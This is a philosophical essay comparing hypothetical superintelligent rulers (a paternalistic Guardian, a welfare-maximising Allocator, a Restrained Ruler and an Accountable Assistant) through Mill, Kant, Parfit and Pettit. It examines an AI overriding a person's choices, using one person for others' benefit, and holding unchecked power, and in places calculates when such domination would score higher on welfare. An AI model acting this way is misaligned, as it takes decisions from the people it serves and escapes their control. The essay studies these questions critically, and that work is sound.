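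This requirement seems too strong. A depressed man who thinks his friendships are worthless is surely still better off for having them. The requirement also fits benefits better than harms. Ten years of debt could make the cook miserable, whatever she thought of the Guardian's reasons for preventing it. Even Sumner accepts the hedonist's view that physical pain is typically bad for us because of how it feels.

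Endorsement can also come after the fact. In Ronald Dworkin's example, parents make a child practise music and she is later glad they did. If later approval were enough, a powerful agent could justify its coercion by producing that approval. He therefore requires the approval to be genuine, which excludes brainwashing, and accepts the coercion only if it is brief and limited enough to leave the child's choices open should she never approve. *Liberalism and Paternalism (2009)* calls his limits on later endorsement arbitrary, and adds that people hold many of their convictions without much reflection and that the law inevitably helps to shape them. The Accountable Assistant would shape convictions too, simply by giving advice. But even if the exact limit is arbitrary, Ronald Dworkin needs one, because otherwise a ruler with enough control over people's minds would automatically meet his requirement.

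### Mill's argument against the good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argues that even a faultless ruler would damage the people it ruled. He responds to the old saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He grants that under such a despot the laws would be good, the taxes light and the officials well chosen. He calls this a huge concession, since the despot would have to see everything and supervise it all in only twenty-four hours a day. A superintelligence might not have this difficulty, but Mill says his argument does not depend on it.

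Mill argues that people have little reason to think hard about a question if their thinking will have no effect. Under a despot, they can at most make suggestions about public affairs, so all but a few stop learning about them and lose the ability to judge them. He thinks their feelings narrow too, because people come to care about things by doing something for them, and someone with nothing to do for his country will not care for it. He contrasts this with Athens, where ordinary citizens sat on large juries and voted in the assembly. In his view, having to weigh other people's interests teaches citizens to take those interests seriously, and Englishmen got a lesser form of this training from jury service and parish offices.

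Mill concludes that a good despot may do more damage than a bad one. A bad despot who has satisfied his own appetites may leave people alone, but a good one insists on making them run their affairs better than they know how to. Mill's example is Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the minister of Louis XIV, whose regulations tied French manufacturers to fixed processes. He also thinks the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too spiritless to rebel against Tiberius.

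If Mill is right, the Guardian's people will gradually lose abilities that make a life go well on almost any theory of welfare. Even on a hedonist theory they would be worse off, since bored and passive people enjoy less. But Mill's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He relies partly on insulting generalisations about "Orientals" and southern Europeans, and Rome and Athens differed from other societies in many ways besides how much their citizens took part in government. He also admits that ordinary life exercises people's intelligence even under a despot. His argument is therefore most convincing against a ruler that manages everything, and much less convincing against a Guardian that lets people run their own affairs and cancels one transfer in ten years.

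The Guardian could also train the abilities that its rule would otherwise weaken, by teaching people to argue and plan and letting them make as many decisions as possible, including some bad ones. Mill considers a despot who educates his people, and argues that any education that makes them more than machines will eventually make them want control over their own actions. He notes that even a Jesuit education had this effect on the leaders of the French Enlightenment.

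Suppose Mill is right and the Guardian's well-trained people demand control. If the Guardian gives way, it becomes something like the Accountable Assistant. If it refuses, they will resent it, and their comfort will fall below 10. It could train them so that the demand never arose, but then it would be shaping their desires, and their contentment would no longer show that they were living well. The argument fails against the Guardian only if people can develop their abilities fully and still be content, without manipulation, to let someone else make the final decisions. Mill thought this impossible, though some people who trust their doctors or religious superiors seem to manage it in part of their lives. If a whole population could do so, his argument about lost abilities would fail, and the objection would have to be that using those abilities to govern one's own life is good in itself.

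Mill also describes a ruler much like the Restrained Ruler, a despot who keeps absolute power but lets people govern themselves in practice. This would remove many of the evils of despotism. Sooner or later, though, most people will oppose something the despot wants. He must then defer to them, which makes him a constitutional king, or else suppress them or live in permanent conflict with them. The Restrained Ruler always defers, by stipulation. Even so, Mill says, its people could never forget that they were free only by its permission. If that knowledge weakens their initiative, they should have lower welfare than the Assistant's people.

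### How much autonomy would have to count

Suppose autonomy is one ingredient of welfare and comfort, meaning how good life feels, is the other. The original figures become comfort scores. Under the Guardian each person has 10 for comfort and 2 for autonomy, and under the Accountable Assistant 8 for comfort and 9 for autonomy. If *w* is the share of welfare that depends on autonomy, a person's welfare is:

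(1 − *w*) × comfort + *w* × autonomy

This gives 10 − 8*w* under the Guardian and 8 + *w* under the Assistant, so the Assistant ranks higher when *w* exceeds 2/9, or about 22 per cent. The Guardian offers 2 more points of comfort but 7 fewer of autonomy, so even people who think comfort matters twice as much as autonomy should prefer the Assistant.

If a more capable Guardian raised comfort to 20, welfare under it would be 20 − 18*w*, and the Assistant would rank higher only if *w* exceeded 12/19, or about 63 per cent.

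| Weight on autonomy | Guardian, comfort 10 | Guardian, comfort 20 | Accountable Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

For any weight on autonomy below 1, the Guardian ranks above the Assistant if it provides enough comfort. At equal weights, comfort must exceed 15. The formula therefore does not reliably rule out domination by a superintelligence that improves life enormously. A Guardian that interfered less would need to provide less comfort to rank higher. If it blocked only the most disastrous choices and left people's autonomy at 7, the Assistant would rank above it only when the weight on autonomy exceeded one half, even if the Guardian's comfort were 10.

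The 2 and the 9 are invented, like the original figures, and nobody knows the right weight. People may also differ in how much autonomy contributes to their welfare. But the main assumption is that comfort can make up for lost autonomy at a constant rate. London and Heidari deny that every part of a person's life fits on a single scale, and hold that people are entitled to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life. If control over one's own life were one of these areas and the minimum were above 2, the Guardian would be unacceptable even with a comfort level of 20 or 200. A Guardian that met the minimum could still outrank the Assistant.

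Counting autonomy as part of welfare lowers the Allocator's standing much less than the Guardian's. Suppose the Allocator lets its nine beneficiaries run their own lives, so that each has 12 for comfort and 9 for autonomy, while the person it uses has 0 for both. At equal weights, total welfare is 94.5 under the Allocator, 85 under the Assistant and 60 under the Guardian. Ranked by total welfare, the Allocator stays ahead of the Assistant as long as autonomy's weight is below 28/37, or about 76 per cent. The person it uses loses autonomy as well as comfort, but the total can still be higher because the other nine gain.

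## The Kantian objection from respect and consent

In the last calculation, the Allocator still ranked above the Accountable Assistant because nine people's gains outweighed everything one person lost, including her autonomy. Kantians object to letting other gains make up for such a loss. They think each person has a claim to decide about her own life, and that an agent wrongs her by overriding that claim even if she ends up better off. They can accept all the figures and still think the Guardian had no right to cancel the cook's transfer.

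### Kant on humanity and on paternal government

The Formula of Humanity comes from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kleingeld explains in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* that by "humanity" Kant means people's capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of their inclinations. The formula forbids using a person merely as a means and also requires us to treat people as ends. Someone who ignores a drowning man's cries for help doesn't use him but still fails to treat him as an end.

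Kant's best-known example of using someone is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. The lender, Kant writes, "cannot possibly agree" to the borrower's way of behaving towards him, and so cannot share the borrower's end. Much of the later debate over what it means to use someone merely as a means concerns how to read this passage.

Eight years later, in *Theory and Practice*, Kant considered a ruler who treats his subjects as a father treats his children. The ruler decides how they ought to be happy, and they have to rely on his judgement and kindness. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* distinguishes this sense of the word from another Kant used, which describes a state where the same person makes and carries out the laws. A government could keep those powers separate and still be despotic in the paternal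 sense. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) takes Kant to reject even benevolent paternalism.

One of Kant's reasons is that people disagree about what happiness consists in, so a law that applies to everyone can't be based on it. This works no better against the Guardian than Mill's point about general presumptions, because the Guardian can decide each case separately and could even go by the cook's own idea of happiness. His other reason, that the law may restrict a person's freedom only to make it compatible with everyone else's, still applies. The cook's restaurant wouldn't limit anyone else's freedom, so the law has no grounds for stopping her, even though she would be happier without the restaurant.

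Kant does let governments promote prosperity, for instance by restricting imports, if this keeps the state strong enough to protect people's rights. Although he praised independence, he denied the vote to women, servants and day labourers, and Kleingeld notes that until the mid-1790s he failed to object to the enslavement of people he regarded as non-white. Present-day Kantians extend his principles to all adults, as the arguments for those principles seem to require.

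### How the Guardian and the Allocator go wrong

On Kleingeld's reading, an agent uses a person as a means only if, in the agent's own reasoning, that person serves to promote the agent's ends. A passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger for the jogger's own sake isn't using her. The Guardian isn't using the cook either, since it cancels the transfer for her sake. It wrongs her by replacing an end she had set herself, running a restaurant, with one it has chosen for her, a comfortable life without debt. The Allocator doesn't act for the sake of the person it uses, but needs her body or her labour to benefit nine other people.

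Much depends on the Guardian's motives. Kleingeld also imagines a man who roams the parks looking for people to resuscitate because he wants to be famous. He uses the jogger merely as a means even though he saves her life. A superintelligence might be like him if it cared only about achieving a high welfare score and saw the cook as one of ten places to raise it. Kleingeld thinks the man's rescue is still permissible because he does what duty requires, though for a bad reason, like a shopkeeper who charges children the normal price only because it is good for business. The Guardian could use this defence only if it had a duty to cancel the transfer, and Kantians deny that it has one.

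Kerstein, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, counts more cases as using someone. On his account, a doctor who treats a patient to save the patient's life uses the patient, though permissibly. Parfit finds this implausible. If Kerstein is right, the Guardian does use the people it protects, and we need to ask whether it uses them merely as means.

### Three tests of consent

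Most answers to that question require some kind of consent. The table shows how three versions of this requirement apply to the cancelled transfer and to the Allocator's use of one person, assuming that both agents act openly and that the Guardian counts as using the cook.

| Consent required | The Guardian | The Allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Actual: the person agrees | Fails | Fails |
| Possible: the person could stop the act by refusing | Fails | Fails |
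| Rational: the person would have sufficient reason to agree | Passes | Disputed |

Requiring actual consent is too strict as it stands, because people sometimes seem to do nothing wrong when they act without it. A doctor may try an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient when nothing else could save his life. In a more trivial example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, someone moves, without asking first, so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes.

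The requirement can also be too easy to meet. In another of Kleingeld's examples, a genocidal dictator performs dangerous medical experiments on her victims. One of them, a utilitarian, consents because he believes the results will help many people, but she would have used him anyway. Kleingeld concludes that the agent must make its use of people conditional on their consent, as a matter of moral principle. An Allocator that happened to pick a volunteer would therefore still be in the wrong, because it would have used someone unwilling just as readily. This solves the dictator case but not Cohen's, because the woman avoiding the light doesn't make what she does conditional on anyone's consent.

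Under Kleingeld's requirement, it also matters why the Restrained Ruler never acts against anyone's choice. The Ruler may refrain on principle, or only because it prefers to. If it is only a preference, the Ruler resembles Kleingeld's slave owner, who lets the people he enslaves rest during the hottest part of the day but would still make them work if he felt like it.

Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard ask whether the person can consent at all. For O'Neill, a person can consent to an act only if she could prevent it by refusing. A customer tricked into paying for an unnecessary repair can't refuse the trick, because he doesn't know about it. A mugger's victim knows what is happening, but the mugger will take the wallet whatever she says. The cook is in the same position as the mugger's victim, because her objection doesn't stop the cancellation.

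As Kleingeld reads her, Korsgaard asks whether the nature of the act makes consent impossible. Deception makes it impossible, since a person who knowingly agreed to it would not be deceived. But people can agree to let someone block their payments, and an extreme altruist could agree to give up his organs. On this reading, the Guardian and the Allocator would fail the test only if they hid what they were doing. Kleingeld thinks this permits too much. Kant condemned even giving up a tooth for transplant into someone else's mouth, so he almost certainly would not have approved of taking a person's organs by force.

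Kerstein raises difficulties for O'Neill's test. The collapsed jogger can't refuse resuscitation, but nobody thinks the passer-by wrongs her. The test could be revised so that an agent uses someone merely as a means only if the agent made that person unable to consent. But then a man who sexually assaults someone whom a stranger has drugged would not count as using his victim merely as a means, which is absurd. An Allocator could likewise pass the revised test by using only people whom somebody else had locked up. The revised test also condemns someone who lies to his sister-in-law to keep a surprise party secret. These difficulties do little to help the Guardian, because the cook is conscious, knows what the Guardian is doing, and has said no.

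Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, thinks we should require neither actual nor possible consent. Suppose an earthquake has trapped you and a stranger, and rescuers can save either your leg or the stranger's life. If you each had a veto, you could forbid them to save the stranger and the stranger could forbid them to save your leg, so whatever they did would be wrong. Parfit therefore asks what people could *rationally* consent to if they knew all the relevant facts. He thinks we have strong reasons to care about our own well-being and also reasons to care about other people's, so we often have sufficient reason to choose either what is best for us or what is best overall. You could rationally consent to losing your leg to save the stranger, but the stranger could not rationally consent to dying to save your leg, so the rescuers should save the stranger whether or not you agree.

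This test permits the Guardian to cancel the cook's transfer. She has sufficient reason to accept this, because it spares her ten years of debt. She also has sufficient reason to open the restaurant, but Parfit's principle requires only that her reason to accept be sufficient, not that it be decisive. The Guardian might sometimes even be obliged to interfere, because someone about to ruin her own life for no good reason might not be able to rationally consent to being left alone. Parfit acknowledges that, when an act affects only one person, people may think his principle too paternalistic and believe we should treat her as she chooses even if her choice is irrational.

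The Allocator is harder to judge. Parfit imagines a runaway train that will kill five people unless we open a trapdoor and drop a woman, White, in front of it. White could rationally jump to save the five, so he thinks she could rationally consent to our killing her to save them, and his principle permits this even if she refuses. The principle may even require killing her, because the five might not have sufficient reason to accept their own deaths. But the Allocator saves no lives; compared with the Assistant, it raises nine people from 8 to 12 and lowers one from 8 to 0. A utilitarian could say that the total gain of 36 gives that one person sufficient reason to accept a loss of 8. But if the stranger in the earthquake can't rationally choose to die to save one leg, saving nine legs probably wouldn't be a sufficient reason either.

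Kantians reply that Parfit has misread Kant. Kleingeld points out that Kant nowhere permits killing, stealing or making false promises on the grounds that the victim could rationally have consented. She adds that even if you have a duty to consent, someone who uses you without your consent uses you merely as a means. For example, we may not trick an egoist into giving to a good cause. Kerstein points out that on the view Parfit later developed in *On What Matters* (2011), even the surgeon who kills a patient who had been begging for his life, in order to take his organs, might not be using him merely as a means.

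Parfit can accept that such a killing may be wrong, but he denies that rational consent, or the ban on using people merely as means, explains why. He would ask instead whether the harm is the only way to achieve a good aim, and whether it is out of proportion to that aim. But then an objection to the Allocator would depend on how much its victim loses and how much the others gain, which Kantians wanted to avoid.

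Kant himself sometimes cared more about possible agreement than about what people actually want. In his essay on theory and practice, he says that a law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse when asked. His example is a war tax levied on everyone in proportion. But this test doesn't help the Guardian much, because the tax pays for a defence that everyone shares, and Kant condemns paternal government in the same essay.

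Parfit's reason for ignoring actual refusals also doesn't apply to the cook. In the earthquake, if everyone had a veto, the rescuers would have no permissible option. Nobody else has a comparable stake in the cook's savings, so the Guardian can respect her refusal without wronging anyone. We could therefore use Parfit's test when people's interests conflict and still require actual consent when a decision concerns mainly one person. This would rule out the Guardian but might permit the Allocator, which most people would find worse. A Kantian who objects to both needs a further reason why the Allocator may not use a person who refuses.

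### Who has the authority to decide

Stephen Darwall's *Value of Autonomy* explains how a ruler who is right about people's good can still fail to respect them by overriding them. On his view, caring about someone means wanting her life to go well for her sake, while respecting her means recognising her authority to make claims and demands, including the demand that others leave some decisions to her. He draws on Feinberg's idea that rights matter because people can claim them, which lets them look others in the eye and feel like their equals.

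A bank clerk refuses to let a customer withdraw her money because he thinks she would waste it on a cruise. He is fond of her and may be right, but the money is hers, and she can demand it without persuading him that the cruise is worth the cost. The Guardian makes the clerk's mistake when it points to its forecast. The forecast is evidence about what would be good for the cook, but her complaint is that the Guardian had no authority to decide.

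A defender of the Guardian might reply that we don't let small children spend their savings freely, and that a superintelligence is further above us than we are above children. Kantians can answer that children are subject to their parents' authority because they can't yet form and follow a plan of life, not because their parents are cleverer. The cook can do both, and she doesn't lose that ability when something much cleverer arrives, just as adults don't lose authority over their lives when they live near a genius. Arneson's example of the spare shirt button is a harder problem for Darwall. Even if the Guardian violates the cook's authority, the violation might be too slight to outweigh ten years of misery, and the distinction between care and respect doesn't give us a way to compare the two.

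Arthur Ripstein develops the political side of Kant's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant held that every rational being has an innate right to freedom. Ripstein interprets this as a right to independence from another person's choice. A person's independence depends on who decides what her body and belongings are for, not on how many options she has. If a rival rents the only suitable premises first, the cook loses her restaurant but still decides what to do with her savings. When the Guardian cancels the transfer, it decides what she may do with her savings, even though she keeps them.

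In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own sheets, and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, and you may never find out. Ripstein thinks the stranger has wronged you anyway, because he used what is yours for a purpose you didn't choose. On this view, the Guardian and the Allocator commit the same basic wrong despite their different motives, since each takes control of something that someone else was entitled to direct.

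Ripstein first called this kind of control "sovereignty" and later "authority". The legal philosopher John Gardner thought the first word inflationary, and the second raises some of the same questions. Property is also a difficulty, because the cook's savings are hers under a particular set of laws, and a law could make all bank deposits subject to the Guardian's approval. The Guardian would then have the legal power to cancel the transfer. To object, Ripstein would need to show that such a law was unjust. He doesn't have this problem with the Allocator, because a person's right to her own body doesn't come from property law.

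### Consent given in advance

Suppose at thirty the cook signs an instruction telling the Guardian to block any payment likely to ruin her, even if she later objects. At forty-five she wants the restaurant and objects to the block. The Guardian can now say it has her actual consent.

Parfit thinks people can rationally give consent that they can't later withdraw. Before anaesthetics, patients agreed to let others hold them down during surgery, knowing the pain would distort their judgement. Someone trapped by the earthquake might tell the rescuers to save the stranger even if she later changed her mind, because stopping halfway would be dangerous. But Parfit thinks people could seldom rationally give such consent to sex, because whether someone is willing at the time changes what the act is. Some other choices seem similar. A woman might sensibly let the Guardian lock away her savings, but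 it would be strange for her to let it choose her husband and hold the wedding over her protests.

The cook's instruction differs from the surgical patient's in how long it lasts and in why she wants to withdraw it. The operation is over within the hour, and the patient begs the surgeon to stop because of the pain. The cook has had fifteen years to think, and she objects because she now cares about something else. To enforce her instruction, the Guardian must give the decision she made at thirty more authority over her life than the one she makes now.

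Kant sets a limit on such agreements. A contract that left someone with duties but no rights would take away her right to make contracts, and so would invalidate itself. No legal transaction, he says, can make a person cease to be her own master. Kleingeld finds the same limit in the Formula of Humanity. Servants can agree to work for an employer because they keep the right to end the contract. But a master uses even a slave who agreed to be enslaved merely as a means, because the master's principle is to use the slave whether or not the slave continues to consent. Even informed and voluntary consent does not always make an arrangement acceptable. In a case Kerstein discusses, a rich man offers to pay for a poor woman's children to go to excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. A Guardian that offered people comfort in return for permanent control would be proposing a similar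 exchange.

A whole people might also authorise a ruler. Kant holds that if a people declared certain religious doctrines permanently valid, the declaration would be void, because it would prevent their descendants from making progress and correcting past mistakes. If all ten people under the Guardian had voted to install it permanently, this argument implies that the vote would not bind their children. The argument would be less convincing if the Guardian made no mistakes. Kant objects that assuming a ruler can't make mistakes treats him as more than human, but this objection doesn't apply to a superintelligence. The children could still complain, though, that they had never agreed to its rule.

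Revocability lets people correct a ruler's mistakes, and it also helps show whether they still consent. If the cook can cancel her instruction whenever she likes, her leaving it in place is some evidence that she still agrees to it, provided that nobody has manipulated her into agreeing. The Guardian can't infer agreement from her silence when she has no way to cancel. Revocability also makes her present judgement decisive, which matters to a Kantian even if her judgement is worse than the Guardian's.

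An instruction that people can cancel at once won't protect them in a moment of weakness. A gambler who bans himself from a casino wants the ban to hold on the night he feels lucky. One solution is to let people revoke their instructions only after a delay of, say, thirty days. The gambler's ban would hold that night, and the cook, who has wanted her restaurant for years, would only have to wait a month. A Guardian that worked this way would be much closer to the Accountable Assistant.

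Kant, however, thought a people could have no right to force out their head of state, since someone would then have to judge between the people and the ruler, and that judge would be the real head of state. He allowed them only to criticise the government in public. The Assistant avoids this difficulty because it isn't a head of state. The ten people are in the position of its employers, so they can end its contract without rebelling.

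### Can a Kantian rank the four agents?

The ban on using people merely as means is a constraint that rules out certain acts but doesn't by itself rank outcomes. If we add the demand to respect people's authority over their lives, the Guardian and the Allocator both act wrongly, while the Restrained Ruler and the Accountable Assistant may not. This divides the agents into two groups but doesn't rank them within either group. If we had to live under either the Guardian or the Allocator, we would need some other basis for choosing.

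Ranking agents by how few violations happen under them can favour an agent that breaks the constraint. Suppose a gang is about to force five people to work for it, and an agent can prevent this only by forcing an innocent sixth person to act as a decoy. One violation is fewer than five, so an agent that forces the sixth person ranks above one that refuses, even though the constraint forbids it. Robert Nozick called the view that we should minimise violations a "utilitarianism of rights", and contrasted it with his own view that rights limit what each of us may do. Philip Pettit drew much the same distinction, between promoting a value and honouring it, and Gerald Dworkin used it against Conly.

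Kerstein considers an exception to the constraint. Someone attacked by two muggers may shove one into the other to get away, even though she uses him without his consent. We might therefore say that a person doesn't use someone merely as a means if she does it to prevent herself or others from being used that way. But this exception would also allow the agent to use the decoy, who hasn't attacked anyone. To rule that out, we would have to limit the exception to using wrongdoers, and it would then no longer permit using one innocent person to save a million from a nuclear attack. Some philosophers, including Kerstein, therefore think that other moral reasons can sometimes outweigh the constraint.

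A ranking could instead count only the violations that the ruler itself commits. The agent that refuses to use the decoy would then rank higher, as the constraint requires, but the gang would force five of the six people to work for it. If none of the six knew which of them they would be, each would have a five in six chance of being forced into something under the agent that refuses, and a one in six chance under the agent that uses a decoy. They would have good reason to prefer the second agent. If they all agreed in advance to let it choose a decoy by lot, and could still withdraw, using the decoy might not violate anyone. Without such an agreement, Kantians have to accept that the agent they regard as blameless could be the more dangerous one to live under.

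Suppose we subtract *v* points from an agent's total welfare for each violation. If the Guardian overrides each of the ten people four times in a lifetime, its total is 100 − 40*v*, which falls below the Assistant's 80 when *v* is more than 0.5. But Kant gives us no value for *v*, and a Guardian that raised everyone's welfare to 20 would stay ahead until *v* reached 3. Kant would reject any such exchange rate between violations and welfare. The alternative is to rank agents first by whether they violate anyone and use welfare only to break ties. But then a ruler that overrode a single choice in a century would rank below one that never interfered with anyone and left everyone with a welfare of 1.

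That is hard to believe as a claim about which ruler would make people better off, but Kantians don't have to make that claim. They can say the constraint applies to whoever chooses the ruler as well as to the ruler. Someone who installs the Guardian over nine other people decides for them who will have final authority over their lives. Even if they would all be better off, she needs their consent, and they may refuse.

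## The republican objection to power held over others

A Kantian would find little to object to in the Restrained Ruler, but republicans object because they think its unused power is enough to make the ten people unfree. "Republican" here refers to a tradition of thought about freedom, not a political party. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit traces the tradition from ancient Rome to the revolutions of seventeenth-century England and eighteenth-century America and France.

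### How Pettit defines domination

Pettit starts from what makes a single choice free. Suppose the cook can keep her job, open a restaurant or move abroad. For Thomas Hobbes, she is free as long as nothing prevents the option she prefers. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought all the options must be open, like doors, including those she doesn't want. Pettit agrees, and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors at will. Even if a doorkeeper leaves them all open, the cook still needs the doorkeeper's permission to go through.

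According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), an agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Cancelling the cook's transfer removes an option, and fining her for opening the restaurant would replace one. Manipulating how she sees the restaurant would also be interference, so the objection would still apply to a Guardian that worked entirely by manipulation.

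The wording of the definition has changed. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), an article on advertising and social media algorithms, quotes a 1996 version, in which one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other is in a position to make. In his book *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote "on an arbitrary basis" instead. The definition covers only choices a person is in a position to make, so the power to stop the cook from living on Mars wouldn't count as domination, since she couldn't live there anyway.

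Pettit calls a power "arbitrary" when nothing checks it, however good the holder's reasons for using it. The Guardian can therefore dominate people even though its decisions are not arbitrary in the sense of capricious or unjustified. Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit later replaced the word. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), his condition for domination is that the person affected does not control the interference. The Guardian meets this condition however good its reasons are, because the cook has no control over what it does.

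Simpson explains control with a locked drinks cabinet. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key and makes her promise to wait at least 24 hours after he asks before returning it. If he asks for it one evening and she refuses, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because he set the terms. If she kept the key because she had decided sobriety was good for him, she would dominate him, despite her goodwill. A Guardian that blocked the cook's payments only on the cook's own revocable instructions would likewise interfere with her choices without dominating her.

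Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, report that some republicans accept control by the person herself, by others who take her side, or by well-designed laws. But republicans widely agree that the protection has to hold whatever the powerful agent comes to want.

### The kindly master and the eyeball test

The standard example is a slave whose master never interferes. On Berlin's view, all the slave's options are open. But he has them only with his master's permission, and nothing would protect him if the master changed his mind. Lovett and Pettit grant that a kindly master's slave may be better off than a cruel master's, but they think both slaves are dominated in the same sense. Pettit finds the same relation in a marriage where law or custom gives the husband powers his wife lacks, even if he is indulgent or wishes he didn't have them.

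The slave of a kind master has reason to worry that the master will turn cruel, but this worry shrinks as the change becomes less likely. Pettit thinks the slave can also object to living under someone who is able to interfere, and that this objection doesn't weaken as interference becomes less likely.

No law could protect everyone against every possible interference, so republicans have to say how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test concerns people's reasons, not their feelings. A timid woman passes if her neighbours have no power to interfere with her, even if she blushes when they look at her, while a slave who stares his master down fails because his master can still interfere with him.

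The protection has to cover the basic liberties, which for Pettit include speech, religion, association, movement and changing one's occupation. It need not rule out trivial penalties, and social disapproval can provide some of it in place of law. The test allows large differences in wealth. One citizen may travel by private plane and another by bus, provided the bus passenger has no reason to fear or defer to the other. Pettit applies the test to persons rather than single choices because he thinks people can have equal status as free persons even if their options differ. *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) argues that, for most purposes other than rhetoric, republicans would do better to talk about free choices than free persons.

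### What the objection does to the ranking

The cook opens her restaurant under the Restrained Ruler because the Ruler allows it. She doesn't need permission under the Accountable Assistant, so republicans rank the Assistant higher. But the two agents have identical welfare lists, so no welfare criterion captures the difference that republicans care about most.

A republican might reply that the lists shouldn't be identical. According to Lovett and Pettit, republicans usually value freedom from domination for reasons connected with a person's own well-being. They could say that the 8s measure only how life feels, and that the Assistant's people are better off on a fuller measure. Rainer Forst and other Kantian republicans can't say this as easily, because they don't base the value of non-domination on well-being. For them, the Assistant would be better even if its people were no better off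 on any measure.

The Guardian and the Ruler have the same power, so on Pettit's definition they dominate people equally, even though only the Guardian uses its power. Pettit thinks freedom from interference is relevant when two regimes do equally well or badly on domination, which puts the Ruler ahead. Breaking the tie by welfare would instead favor the Guardian, by 10 to 8. A republican could then rank the Assistant first, the Ruler second and the Guardian third, whereas welfarists put the Guardian above the other two. The Allocator would also do badly, because if it could have picked any of the ten people to use, it dominates all of them, including the nine it benefits.

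### The gentle giant

Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter think a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. Kramer's best-known example, which Simpson describes, is a giant who could subdue everyone around him but never will, because he prefers to live alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer concludes that the giant dominates his neighbours but doesn't make them any less free.

Kramer and Carter consider which actions a person can combine, so this view doesn't commit them to saying that the slaves of kindly masters are usually free. As Pettit reports the idea, a penalty reduces someone's overall freedom because she can no longer both take the penalized option and escape the penalty. Similarly, we can say that a slave who may go to market only as long as he flatters his master can't both go to market and keep his self-respect.

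That matters because Pettit's argument from flattery is that, on a probability view, a slave could free himself by changing his master's wishes, just as Hobbes's prisoner could free himself by changing his own. Pettit insists that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful". Kramer and Carter can agree, since a slave who has to keep flattering his master has lost many combinations of actions. But the giant's neighbours don't have to flatter him. He will go on meditating even if they insult or ignore him, so the argument from flattery can't show that they are unfree.

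*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) finds a dilemma in Pettit's response to Kramer and Carter. One option is for him to concede that domination doesn't limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. On that view, anyone who approved of the Guardian would be free under it, and so would a slave who thought his kindly master was good for him. Pettit could hardly accept this without giving up his main example.

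Republicans don't ignore probability, but they apply it at a different point. We can work out the chance that an agent will interfere by multiplying two numbers, the chance that it comes to want to interfere and the chance that it succeeds if it does. Suppose, to give the Restrained Ruler a small flaw, that there is one chance in a million of its ever wanting to interfere, and that it would certainly succeed. The Assistant is less steady. It has one chance in ten of wanting to interfere, but people would stop it in all but one case in 100,000. The overall chance is the same, one in a million:

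| Agent | Chance of wanting to interfere | Chance of succeeding if it wants to | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained Ruler | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accountable Assistant | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If only the overall chance of interference mattered, people would be equally free under both agents. Lovett and Pettit want the chance of success to be as low as possible, however unlikely the agent is to want to interfere, so they would say people are much freer under the Assistant. They would have to say so even if the Assistant were somewhat more likely to interfere overall, at two in a million. Someone choosing between the two agents might reasonably ask what she gains for the extra risk. Republicans would answer that she no longer depends on anyone's goodwill, but this will probably not satisfy people who don't already value that independence for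 its own sake.

Simpson worries that this debate will end in a standoff over words. "She will not interfere, but she could" makes a person sound unfree, while "She could interfere, but she will not" makes the same person sound free. He also points out that Kramer's giant does not make republican freedom impossible in practice, because no such giants exist and a state might be able to protect people from one. But a superintelligence could be a real case of Kramer's giant, one that no state could restrain.

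According to Simpson, Pettit thinks a powerful agent's own psychology can remove domination only if it makes the agent unable to interfere, as a phobia does. A giant who fainted at the sight of a village wouldn't dominate the villagers, but one who merely thought it wrong to attack them would, because he could still attack if his convictions changed or he failed to live up to them.

### Whether anyone could be free

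Simpson's own objection is that republicans set a standard nobody could meet. The state protects citizens from one another, and according to Pettit the citizens keep the state in check because they can resist it together. But a crowd that can bring down a government can also attack any one person in the crowd. If other people's goodwill doesn't count as protection, everyone is at the mercy of everyone else. Simpson calls this polyadic domination, meaning domination by several people who could interfere if they acted together.

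He imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could together. If one is hostile and two are kind, the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of both kind masters, since either could join the hostile one. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds before they could interfere, but the slave still does as he likes only because they let him.

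A more realistic case is a Dalit man, a member of India's lowest castes, drawing water from a village well that upper castes also use. People have lynched Dalits for this within living memory. Suppose everyone in this village has come to reject caste, and the man draws water without fear. Only his neighbours' convictions protect him. A republican who says a master's kindness is not enough seems bound to say that the villagers' convictions aren't enough either.

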